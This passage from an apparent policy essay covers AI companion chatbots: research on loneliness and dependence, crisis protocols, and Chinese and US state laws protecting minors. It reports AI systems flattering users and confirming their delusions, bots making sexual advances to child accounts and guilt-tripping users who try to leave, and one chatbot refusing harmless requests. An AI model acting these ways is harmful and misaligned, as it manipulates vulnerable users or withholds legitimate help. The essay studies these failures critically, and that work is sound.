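Other comparisons suggest that companions are neither especially addictive nor especially good for loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, in the three-week Replika trial described earlier, word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later. The same review cites a study in which a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than a highly supportive chatbot did.

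*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Those who kept up intensive use, companionship or personal disclosure tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people face to face. The links were small, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers also measured time with people and well-being at the same moment, so people who already felt worse may have stayed at home and talked to their characters.

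In the newest experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person. The amount they worked and their general well-being didn't change. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later among the 442 participants who answered.

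Participants knew which group they were in, and people who accept money to give up AI may not be typical. Still, the result suggests that affectionate chatbots aren't the whole problem, because 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Some said that without it, they took their questions to friends or colleagues instead. If practical help displaces contact with other people, banning chatbots from saying "I missed you" won't prevent that. This doesn't mean companies owe people a worse assistant, but an assistant could more often suggest asking someone who knows.

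Companies also lack a good way to measure dependence in an individual. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' accounts of their own dependence didn't match some existing measures, particularly those based on time. A novelist may spend six hours a day with a chatbot and be fine. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in AI romances, concluded that the same system can intensify both good and bad emotional states. This supports the situation approach and shows why an alarm triggered by hours alone would often be wrong.

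### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious trouble in ChatGPT.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

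OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the figures depend on its definitions and its software. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. People with psychosis use chatbots too, and any service with 800 million weekly users will include many who are suicidal. But a general assistant still needs a crisis protocol, because a company that knows of a million such users a week can't treat them as unforeseeable.

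Anthropic, which counted conversations rather than people, reported in June 2025 that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude had an emotional or personal purpose. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 percent. Because companies count different things, we can't tell from these figures whose users are worse off.

### Delusions that a chatbot reinforces

Some people have become convinced during long conversations with a chatbot that they had made a world-changing discovery, uncovered a conspiracy or awakened a conscious machine. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", though it isn't a diagnosis. The likely cause is sycophancy, which comes from training chatbots for approval. Each reply may be defensible by itself, but as Xu and colleagues explain, people can take agreement from a chatbot that seems knowledgeable as evidence, and each agreement makes the belief harder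 to correct.

Tests confirm that models can reinforce a user's delusions. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusion gradually grew. All eight tended to confirm the delusion to some degree, and in about 40 percent of the conversations the model never suggested help or tried to bring the user back to reality. The models did worse when the scripted user only hinted at the delusion. However, scripted tests don't measure the effects on real people, and developers have since replaced these models.

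Evidence from patients is more limited. Danish psychiatrists searched the health records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, often by strengthening a delusion. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. But notes like these can't show who would have become ill anyway.

Chatbots are known to agree with and elaborate delusions, and in some credible cases this seems to have made someone worse. Nobody has established that chatbots cause psychosis in people with no prior susceptibility, or that they have made psychosis more common. Companies have a duty to protect users even before those questions are settled. A company has no good reason to let its model tell a frightened man that his neighbours really are watching him. Without diagnosing him, the model can say that this sounds terrifying, decline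 to build on the theory, and suggest that he talk to someone he trusts.

### What a crisis protocol does

A crisis protocol is a company's procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and responding to them. A good one has several steps:

1. **Detect.** Software reads each message together with what came before it. "I won't need the flat after Friday" may mean a house move or a suicide plan.
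2. **Judge the urgency.** The system distinguishes a passing dark thought from a plan with a method and a date, and tries to recognise fiction or academic questions.
3. **Change the conversation.** The chatbot drops any character it is playing, asks directly about safety and refuses to give information about methods.
4. **Connect the user to a person.** It gives a crisis line that works where the user is, such as 988 in the United States, or tells them to call emergency services.
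5. **Bring in someone else.** In the most serious cases, the company may have staff review the chat or contact somebody who can help.
6. **Remember.** The chatbot doesn't return to cheerful role-play two messages later, and the company records what happened so that it can find failures.

The third step often goes wrong when a chatbot tries to be kind. Xu and colleagues warn that it may comfort people so well that they put off getting help. In an acute emergency, they want it to interrupt the conversation and say plainly that the situation is urgent. But they don't want it to treat every mention of pain or disability as an emergency, because someone with a chronic illness shouldn't get a hotline number each time she describes her day.

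State laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to detect signs that a user may be at risk and refer the user to help. California's SB 243 requires a company that runs a companion chatbot to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. New York requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users to crisis services. Washington's law also covers detection of eating disorders and requires reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. None of these three laws requires a company to contact anyone else about an adult user.

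Singer and Sheehan (2026) observe in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that California gives companies considerable freedom in how they prevent self-harm and relies on transparency and the threat of lawsuits. This flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months. But the number of crisis referrals is a poor measure of safety, because it rises when a company detects more crises, when its software raises more false alarms, and when more of its users are in danger.

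In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous. But ChatGPT directly answered 78 percent of those in the next most dangerous category, while Gemini often refused even harmless requests for statistics. A company that tests only whether its chatbot refuses dangerous questions would notice that ChatGPT was too willing to answer, but not that Gemini was too cautious.

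OpenAI's own tests that October used deliberately difficult conversations. An updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of those about suicide and self-harm and 97 percent of those about emotional reliance, up from 77 and 50 percent for the version it replaced. The clinicians who advised OpenAI agreed about whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even a perfect score would partly reflect whose judgement the company had chosen. These models have successors too, and a company needs to test each one. It also needs to test long conversations, because OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on, and people in distress are among those most likely to have long conversations.

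### China's Interim Measures

China regulates the emotional relationship itself more directly than any US state does. Its Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the excluded services, which include customer service, work assistants and education if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

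The December 2025 draft covered any "emotional interaction", which could have included nearly every chatbot. Adding "continuing" narrows this, but a general assistant that somebody talks to every night about a divorce may still be covered. Singer and Sheehan report one scholar's proposed technical test, which would count a dialogue as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. Many general assistants could meet the last two when a user is upset.

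The Measures forbid companies from flattering users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction that damages their real relationships, or emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They also forbid companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact or create dependence. US chatbot laws mostly don't regulate companies' goals for adult users, but a regulator enforcing the Measures' rule would have to obtain internal documents to prove a violation.

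シティユーワ法律事務所's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also contains rules that are much easier to check. A company must remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If someone shows signs of excessive dependence, it must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. This last rule seems to prohibit both the guilt trip and the cliffhanger without requiring anyone to prove harm or define manipulation. It is the best rule in the Measures, and other countries could copy it without adopting the rest.

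If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact, whose details it has to request at registration. The draft went further and required a human to take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm, but the final text dropped this requirement. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat that seemed private could make things worse.

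Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the Measures encourage companies to expand companionship services for older people. Companies must guide older users towards healthy use, warn them prominently of risks, and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. The draft banned AI systems from imitating an older user's relatives, but the final text does not. Ruth could therefore talk to a copy of her husband's voice, subject to the general rules on dependence. Minors, however, may not have virtual partners or relatives.

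Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a safety assessment, as must any new service before launch. The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for ordinary violations and 200,000 yuan for those that harm someone's life, health or safety, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The authorities can also stop the service, which is a much bigger threat to a large company than the fines.

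The Measures are meant to prevent emotional dependence, but they have already led companies to take companions away from people who may have depended on them. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down personalised agents on Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most popular chatbots, on the day the Measures took effect. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to the new rules, though Doubao's stated reason was a "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that some users objected because they had long relationships with their agents. The Measures require notice when a service closes, and these users got some. Doubao also let people export their conversations until 15 October before deleting them.

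*China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who want social comfort. Xu and colleagues expect people who lose an AI companion to look for a less regulated one rather than find a friend. A gradual withdrawal, with help for the most attached, would have served these users better than a single closing date for everyone.

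### Privacy, stigma and paternalism

Protective measures such as alerting emergency contacts can themselves do harm. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of people with suicidal plans and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If 150 of every 100,000 users have such plans, as in OpenAI's estimate, the detector will flag 135 of them and about 1,000 other people, so only about one alert in eight will be correct.

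Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little damage, but calling that person's mother, husband or employer could do a great deal. Some users would stop confiding in anything, and a woman who had written about leaving a violent husband might find that the company had called him. Companies should therefore require much stronger evidence before contacting somebody than before displaying a number, and have a trained person check the case where time allows. It would be better to let adults choose whether to name a contact, change their choice at any time, and know in advance what would trigger a call. China limits its requirement to people who clearly show that they are in extreme danger, which helps, but companies still have to rely on software to identify those cases.

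Protecting users by diagnosing them carries a particular risk of stigma. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and proposes adding mental condition. This would cover people whom an age limit misses, but it would also encourage companies to infer illnesses from private chats and keep records that insurers, employers or hackers would find valuable. A chatbot can respond safely to a delusion or a suicidal message without recording that the user has schizophrenia or depression.

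The hardest objection is that an adult may know she depends on a chatbot and prefer it that way. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts American law, which leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as suicide, with a Chinese approach that treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect them throughout the relationship. The paper slightly overstates the difference, since American consumer law also forbids unfair practices that don't threaten anyone's life. But the two approaches do differ on whether dependence alone justifies intervention.

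Dependence alone is a weak reason to intervene against an adult's wishes, because people also depend on pets, churches and television, and the long-term studies found small average effects. It is a much better reason to restrict the company. If Ruth wants to talk to a chatbot every evening, nobody should stop her. But the company can be required not to train it to make her need it more, to let her leave without pressuring her to stay, and to have it mention her neighbour now and then. These requirements don't override her choice. Interrupting her is justified when she can't breathe or says she wants to die, and even then the chatbot should start by telling her whom to call.

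## Protection of children and teenagers

Few legislators leave children as free as adults to depend on a chatbot. In September 2026, Tobey and colleagues found that every state with a companion chatbot law except New York and Rhode Island imposed heavier duties towards minors, and New York added some the next month. Legislators disagree mainly about how to protect children. They can require companies to take precautions, keep a product away from children until it is safe, or ban particular features.

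### Why age matters

Teenagers can reason well about a neutral question and still judge badly when approval or strong feeling is involved. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) explains that the brain systems that respond to rewards and emotions tend to mature before those that control impulses and weigh risks. A 16-year-old may know that an AI companion is software and still stay up until 3 a.m. talking to it because it sounded hurt.

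Teenagers are also still learning what to expect from other people, and they learn much of it through conflict. A boy whose joke offends a friend has to work out what went wrong and make amends. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees gives teenagers fewer such lessons. A 13-year-old also has little to compare it with, unlike an adult who has had decades of friendships.

A chatbot may harm a teenager in ways that never show in their conversations. A 14-year-old who quarrels with her best friend might tell a chatbot about it every night for a week. Every reply may be kind and sensible, but the chats take the place of an awkward phone call to her friend, and no filter can find that in a transcript. A legislature that wants to prevent this kind of harm has to address how long teenagers use chatbots, what the chatbots remember and when they send notifications, as well as forbidden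 content.

So far this is mostly an inference from developmental science. Neugnot-Cerioli draws on published research and consultations with experts and companies, and acknowledges that studies of long-term effects lag behind the products. She also stresses that teenagers may benefit more than adults from well-designed help, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation. The evidence is stronger for cautious default settings than for keeping teenagers away from chatbots altogether.

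### What teenagers use chatbots for

About two thirds of American teenagers used AI chatbots in 2025, and about three in ten used them daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites. In a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, the charity Internet Matters found that 64 percent had used a chatbot, mostly for schoolwork and information.

ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot in both countries, used by 59 percent of teenagers in the American survey and 43 percent of children in the British one. Google's Gemini came second. A law that covered only companion apps would therefore miss the products that most young people use.

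In the British survey, 35 percent said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50 percent among children whom the charity classed as vulnerable, such as those with special educational needs or a health condition requiring professional help. Neugnot-Cerioli also cites research in which teenagers with weaker relationships and more stress were especially drawn to a chatbot that behaved like a friend. The children most drawn to humanlike chatbots may therefore also be the ones a bad chatbot could harm most.

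### Tests with teenage users

Several groups tested chatbots in 2025 by posing as teenagers. In a test by the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI bots through children's accounts. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation. Campaigners chose the bots and decided what counted as harm, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an average teenager would encounter it. But a bot should never make sexual advances to a child's account, so even a few clear examples are enough to show a failure.

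In a *JAMA Network Open* study, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots, some companions and some general assistants, on three emergencies described in a teenager's words: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and drug use. General assistants responded appropriately 83 percent of the time, and companions 22 percent. Assistants referred the teenager to help in 73 percent of cases, and companions in 11 percent. The study covered only 75 conversations, so the exact figures could easily change, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

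The Boston psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as three troubled teenagers and put six bad ideas to each of ten therapy and companion bots. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. None supported trying cocaine, but nine of the ten agreed that a depressed girl should stay in her room for a month. They seem to have recognised a well-known danger but missed an ordinary one, as one would expect from a sycophantic model.

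The Center for Countering Digital Hate opened ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and obtained advice on self-harm, extreme dieting and drugs. It then sent the same 60 prompts to OpenAI's model 20 times each and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 answers harmful. But it sent those prompts through the interface for software developers, which doesn't pass on an account's age. The widely quoted 53 percent therefore measures how the model answered users in general rather than how ChatGPT answered children.

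Companies have since replaced these models, and Character.AI has stopped offering the product to minors. None of the four tests ran the same conversations from both a teenager's account and an adult's, so they can't show how much difference a company's teen protections made.

### Reasonable precautions

Most of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws require companies to take reasonable measures once they know, or have reason to know, that a user is a minor. Tobey and colleagues group the usual duties under four headings: blocking sexually explicit content, avoiding tricks, such as points and rewards, that keep children talking, preventing emotional manipulation and dependence, and giving parents tools to manage privacy and screen time.

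This approach judges a company's effort. A company whose chatbot flirts with a 15-year-old once, despite careful training and filters, may have complied, but one that never tested for flirting probably hasn't. The weakness is that a company that avoids learning users' ages can argue that it had no reason to know a user was a minor, although that argument is difficult to make if the user mentioned fifth grade. Colorado and Georgia go further and require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features.

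### Connecticut and the capability test

A stricter approach is to restrict products based on what they could do. California's AB 1064 of 2025 would have banned companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, he feared that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban".

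He had a point. Language models produce answers partly at random, so almost any open-ended chatbot is capable of almost anything at some rate. If a model encouraged self-harm in one conversation in a million, and teenagers had 50 million conversations with it a year, the company could foresee about 50 cases. Supporters of the test can reply that a company shouldn't offer children a product that will foreseeably harm about 50 of them, and that judging companies by their effort leaves regulators to prove carelessness after a child has suffered. But the test ignores both how rare a failure is and how many children the product helps.

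Connecticut nearly adopted the same idea. An official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a committee version that barred minors' access to companions "capable of" listed harms. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking SB5* (2026) that this could amount to a ban for under-18s, because particular outputs are so hard to prevent.

Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which became law on 27 May 2026, has no capability test, though some later summaries, including the one by Tobey and colleagues, still describe one. It also covers fewer products than those summaries suggest, because a companion must be able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The act lets a company offer a companion to a minor if its measures to prevent the listed harms "meet or exceed industry standards". This phrase will be hard to apply while the industry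 has few agreed standards, and if every company is careless, matching the others is little evidence that a company protects minors.

The list is unusually specific about manipulation. From January 2027, companies must take measures to stop a companion from simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation or delete an account. These are almost exactly the guilt trips in the farewell experiments. However, the act covers techniques "intended to extend interaction", so a company might argue that its model learned to do this in training and nobody intended it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the act also does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

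### New York's twelve banned features

New York's second law, S9051B, restricts what chatbots may do with minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Alex Bores, its Assembly sponsor, cited the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames his suicide on conversations with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

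The twelve categories in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) cover a chatbot that does any of the following:

1. Suggests that it is a human or a character who is alive or feels human emotions.
2. States or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure.
3. Presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal.
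4. Flatters the user or is sycophantic.
5. Raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote.
6. Uses health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.
7. Deceives minors about being a machine without feelings.
8. Uses any other design that the attorney general's rules identify as simulating companionship or deceiving minors.
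9. Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults.
11. Puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.
12. Produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that does what the ninth, tenth or twelfth item describes. The first eight are more controversial because they restrict ordinary ways of talking. An exchange with a tutor shows how serious their drawbacks might be.

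A 12-year-old asks whether the opening of her essay is any good. The tutor replies, "I think your first sentence is strong, but the second repeats it." Under the third category, "I think" could turn this into a personal opinion. If the tutor drops those two words, the pupil gets the same help. The Business Council of New York State made a similar complaint about an AI tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". That sentence might also count as flattery if the answer was mediocre, but a tutor could say which step was right instead, and the pupil would learn more. The ban on opinions therefore seems cheap to obey in most lessons. (The council also objected to a ban on the words "I" and "me", which the legislature dropped before passing the bill.)

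The sixth category has a more serious drawback. If a boy tells the tutor on Monday that he has dyslexia and panics in timed tests, it is not allowed to use either fact on Wednesday, and could give him a timed test with long blocks of text. It can probably remember that he struggles with long division, which is hardly personal, but not the information it needs to teach him properly. He would have to explain himself again every time. The law has no exemption for education, and it is uncertain whether a maths tutor would qualify for the exemption for research and technical tools. The attorney general may make rules under the law, and a rule settling this would be useful.

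The watchdog group Common Sense Media, which worked on the bill with its Senate sponsor and the attorney general's office, wanted to stop chatbots from simulating companionship. Memory contributes to that by letting a chatbot ask "How did it go with your dad?" the next day, as a friend would. But a rule could forbid that question and still allow a tutoring chatbot to remember to use larger type for a boy with dyslexia.

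### California's choice between checking age and protecting everyone

California has taken a third route with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. A company that checks ages may exclude minors, which leaves it few duties under the act beyond explaining how it checks.

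If it admits minors, it must turn some features off by default from July 2027, and only a parent may turn them on:

- The chatbot doesn't carry earlier conversations into new ones. Users of 16 and over may still return to a stored chat if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts at most an hour.
- A child can spend at most two hours a day on the company's companion chatbots.

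These defaults are suited to harms that don't show up in a conversation, because they limit how much time a child can spend with the chatbot each day, whatever it says. The act's definition of memory excludes preferences, including educational ones, so the boy with dyslexia would probably be better off in California than in New York.

The act also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot may praise a child, but not in a way that is "disproportionate to the context", which is a more sensible rule for a tutor than New York's unqualified ban on flattery. Companies may tailor advertising to a child's age, approximate location, device and interests expressed in the current session,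 but not to other personal information from the chat.

When a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, let the child connect directly to a crisis line, or do both. It may not alert the parent if that would risk serious harm to the child. For example, a girl might write that her father will hurt her if he finds out why she is upset. A company that reads only her last message could easily miss that warning.

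A company could avoid age checks by applying the protections for children to every user, but few companion apps are likely to do so. Adults would also face the two-hour limit until the company actually knew that they weren't children. A homework app could accept this far more easily than a business that sells artificial partners.

The timing of Adam's Law looks careless. It removes the protections for known minors in the earlier SB 243, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later. If that date is right, California's children will have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

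New York makes a similar choice in a different way. Its bans apply unless the company has used an approved method to check the user's age and does not know the user to be a minor. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the governor's office as saying that companies may not offer the features to anyone "unless the company has first confirmed the user is not a minor". The two conditions can work together, though the Business Council thinks they contradict each other. A company must check before offering the features, but it has still complied if it checks properly and mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult.

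### How age checks work

Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age, from estimating it to checking an identity document. The main methods make different kinds of errors and reveal different information about the user.

| Method | How it works | Typical mistake | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device signal | A phone or app store passes on an age bracket entered at setup | A child uses a parent's tablet | The bracket |
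| Prediction from use | Software estimates age from topics, times of use and account history | A teacher who asks about homework looks like a pupil | Inferences from private chats |
| Face estimation | A model estimates age from a selfie | A 17-year-old looks 19 | A picture of the user's face |
| Identity document | The user photographs a passport or licence | A teenager borrows a sibling's | Name, date of birth and face |
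| Cryptographic proof | A trusted body that knows the user's age confirms only "over 18" | The body has the wrong record | A yes or no |

Eichen and Leong explain that California relies first on the device signal, which sorts users into four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adults. A developer that receives the signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. For websites, where there may be no signal, the attorney general's draft rules accept face estimation, documents and cryptographic proof, but not a user's own statement. Yet the device signal can also be a user's own statement if whoever sets up the phone just enters a date of birth, though parents often set up phones for younger children.

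Face estimation is least reliable at classifying people close to the age limit. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs, and even the best was wrong by about three years on average on one set of photographs. An error of that size makes a 17-year-old hard to classify, though not a 40-year-old. The programs also usually made larger errors with women's faces. Companies can compensate by setting a higher threshold, for example by accepting only people estimated to be at least 21 and asking the rest for other evidence.

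Predicting age from how people use a service has similar problems. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's software had at one stage mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. The table applies that rate to an imaginary service with a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. The other rates in the table are assumptions.

| | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
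| Minors mistaken for adults | 12% | 4% |
| Adults mistaken for minors | 5% | 15% |
| Number of minors treated as adults | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Number of adults treated as minors | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Adults among all those treated as minors | 34% | 58% |

The cautious setting protects another 8,000 minors but inconveniences another 90,000 adults, who must accept the children's version or prove their age. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the children's version. If it mainly rules out sexual role-play, most of these adults will barely notice. If it forgets everything and closes after two hours, many will send a selfie or leave. A company can therefore be more cautious about age if its children's version is good enough for adults. It should also find out which minors it misses, since treating a 13-year-old as an adult is usually worse than making the same mistake with someone who turns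 18 next month.

Age checks also create records that thieves want. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor. Many had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. New York's law requires companies to use such information only for the check and to delete it immediately afterwards, with an exception for other legal duties. Companies must also offer a choice of methods, including at least one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

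### What companies have done

Character.AI went furthest. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It offered them interactive stories instead and introduced age checks. The change ended teenagers' relationships with characters as well as the worst conversations, but it gave those who were attached less than a month to adjust. A teenager who had talked to one character for a year had the same reason to grieve as the adults who lost their companions, and less experience of coping with loss.

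OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but restricts what it does with them. In September 2025 it said that its version for teenagers would not flirt or discuss suicide and self-harm, even in fiction. If a teenager seemed to be in imminent danger, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, the authorities. Later that month it introduced parental controls. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours and turn off memory, voice and image generation. Parents can't read the chats, but they may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers find signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting users' ages. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can verify their age with a selfie.

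Parents have to know about such controls and persuade their child to accept the link, so teenagers whose parents pay little attention are the least likely to have them. California instead keeps the riskier features off until a parent acts, and tells companies to promote their controls.

Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta deleted the passages and said they should never have been there. It then retrained its AI to avoid discussing romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers, and promised parents a way to turn off chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant. The suspension was a sensible precaution, but people also confide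 in assistants, so Meta has to hold its assistant to the same standards.

These changes followed lawsuits, press reports and threats of legislation. Where no statute requires them, companies can reverse them once public attention fades.

### Free expression

Opponents argue that these laws restrict speech that teenagers have a right to hear and that adults have a right to access without showing identification. Recent court decisions have gone both ways. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages. A year later, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, describe that ruling as a product of moral panic that ignored evidence of a more complicated picture. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, courts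 have also blocked a Virginia limit on minors' daily use of social media and a Colorado law requiring warnings on social media.

None of these rulings settles the position of New York's law, because they concerned access to services or warnings on them, while New York also regulates how a chatbot talks. The law's defenders can argue that it leaves every idea available, since a chatbot may still set out the arguments for and against lowering the voting age. It just can't add "Personally, I'd vote for it." This argument is fair for simulated emotion, which is part of how a product presents itself. It is weaker for opinions and flattery, because someone has to read what the chatbot said to decide whether it broke the rule. Connecticut avoided a harder dispute by dropping a clause about prioritizing validation of a minor's beliefs over "factual accuracy". DLA Piper had expected that clause to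 attract claims of political bias.

A pending lawsuit could affect New York's age checks. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reports that the trade group NetChoice has sued to block the state's SAFE for Kids Act, the social media law whose methods the chatbot law borrows. The chatbot law has its own standards that apply if the SAFE for Kids rules aren't in force, but a ruling against compulsory age checks would put those standards in doubt as well.

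### Isolated teenagers and anonymous adults

For a gay 15-year-old in a hostile family, a chatbot may be the only safe place to ask a question. Neugnot-Cerioli sees supportive tools as an opportunity for teenagers who are anxious or isolated, or who have no trusted adult. A total ban would take away that opportunity, and some of these teenagers would probably move to services with fewer safeguards.

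The new laws mostly still let chatbots talk with teenagers about their problems. In New York, a chatbot can respond to feelings that a teenager raises, and California expressly permits age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. Teenagers do lose a chatbot that remembers what they confided the day before and claims to care about them, and some will miss that badly. But a chatbot can explain where to find a support group without pretending to be a romantic partner, and that advice is more useful than the pretense to a teenager who needs other people.

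The incentives California creates are a bigger problem for this teenager than its list of forbidden replies. A company that excludes minors escapes most of the duties, including independent audits, so excluding them may be cheaper than making a safe version. The two-hour limit is also awkward for a 17-year-old who can't ask a parent to change it. The legislature could let older teenagers adjust some defaults, alone or with a school counsellor's help, without letting the company do so.

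The Business Council argues that New York makes all users, including adults, pass an age check before they can use ordinary features. This is nearly true for any chatbot that keeps those features. Someone who wants to ask about an illness or a violent partner may not want to upload a passport first, even if the company promises to delete it. Offering several methods helps, but a selfie also identifies people. Cryptographic proof of age would address the complaint best, because the company would learn only that the user is an adult. Until it is widely available, companies can check fewer people by leaving ordinary help open to everyone and asking for proof of age only for features unsuitable for children.

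## Building the duties into design and testing whether they are kept

Engineers can't build a chatbot to a rule as general as "do not manipulate". They need to know which replies break the rule and how to find them, and someone has to decide how many violations should block a release. Design ethics helps word the rules, and researchers have built many tests for catching violations. Companies mostly set their own limits on how many violations are acceptable.

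### From a value to a requirement

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, is the best-known method for building moral values into technology. Designers work out whom a product affects and what those people value, study how people respond to it, and check which technical features support or hinder those values. They must also consider people who never use the product, such as the husband of a woman who talks to a companion app all evening. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel later proposed recording the results as a hierarchy, with values at the top, more specific norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. A reviewer can then check which norm each requirement serves and whether the requirement is enough.

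In 2024 the engineering association IEEE published Standard 7014 on emulated empathy, meaning technology that detects, responds to or simulates emotions. An app that writes "I missed you" is an example. But the standard is voluntary and mostly concerns the process a company should follow, so two companies could follow it and still disagree about whether their apps should write that sentence.

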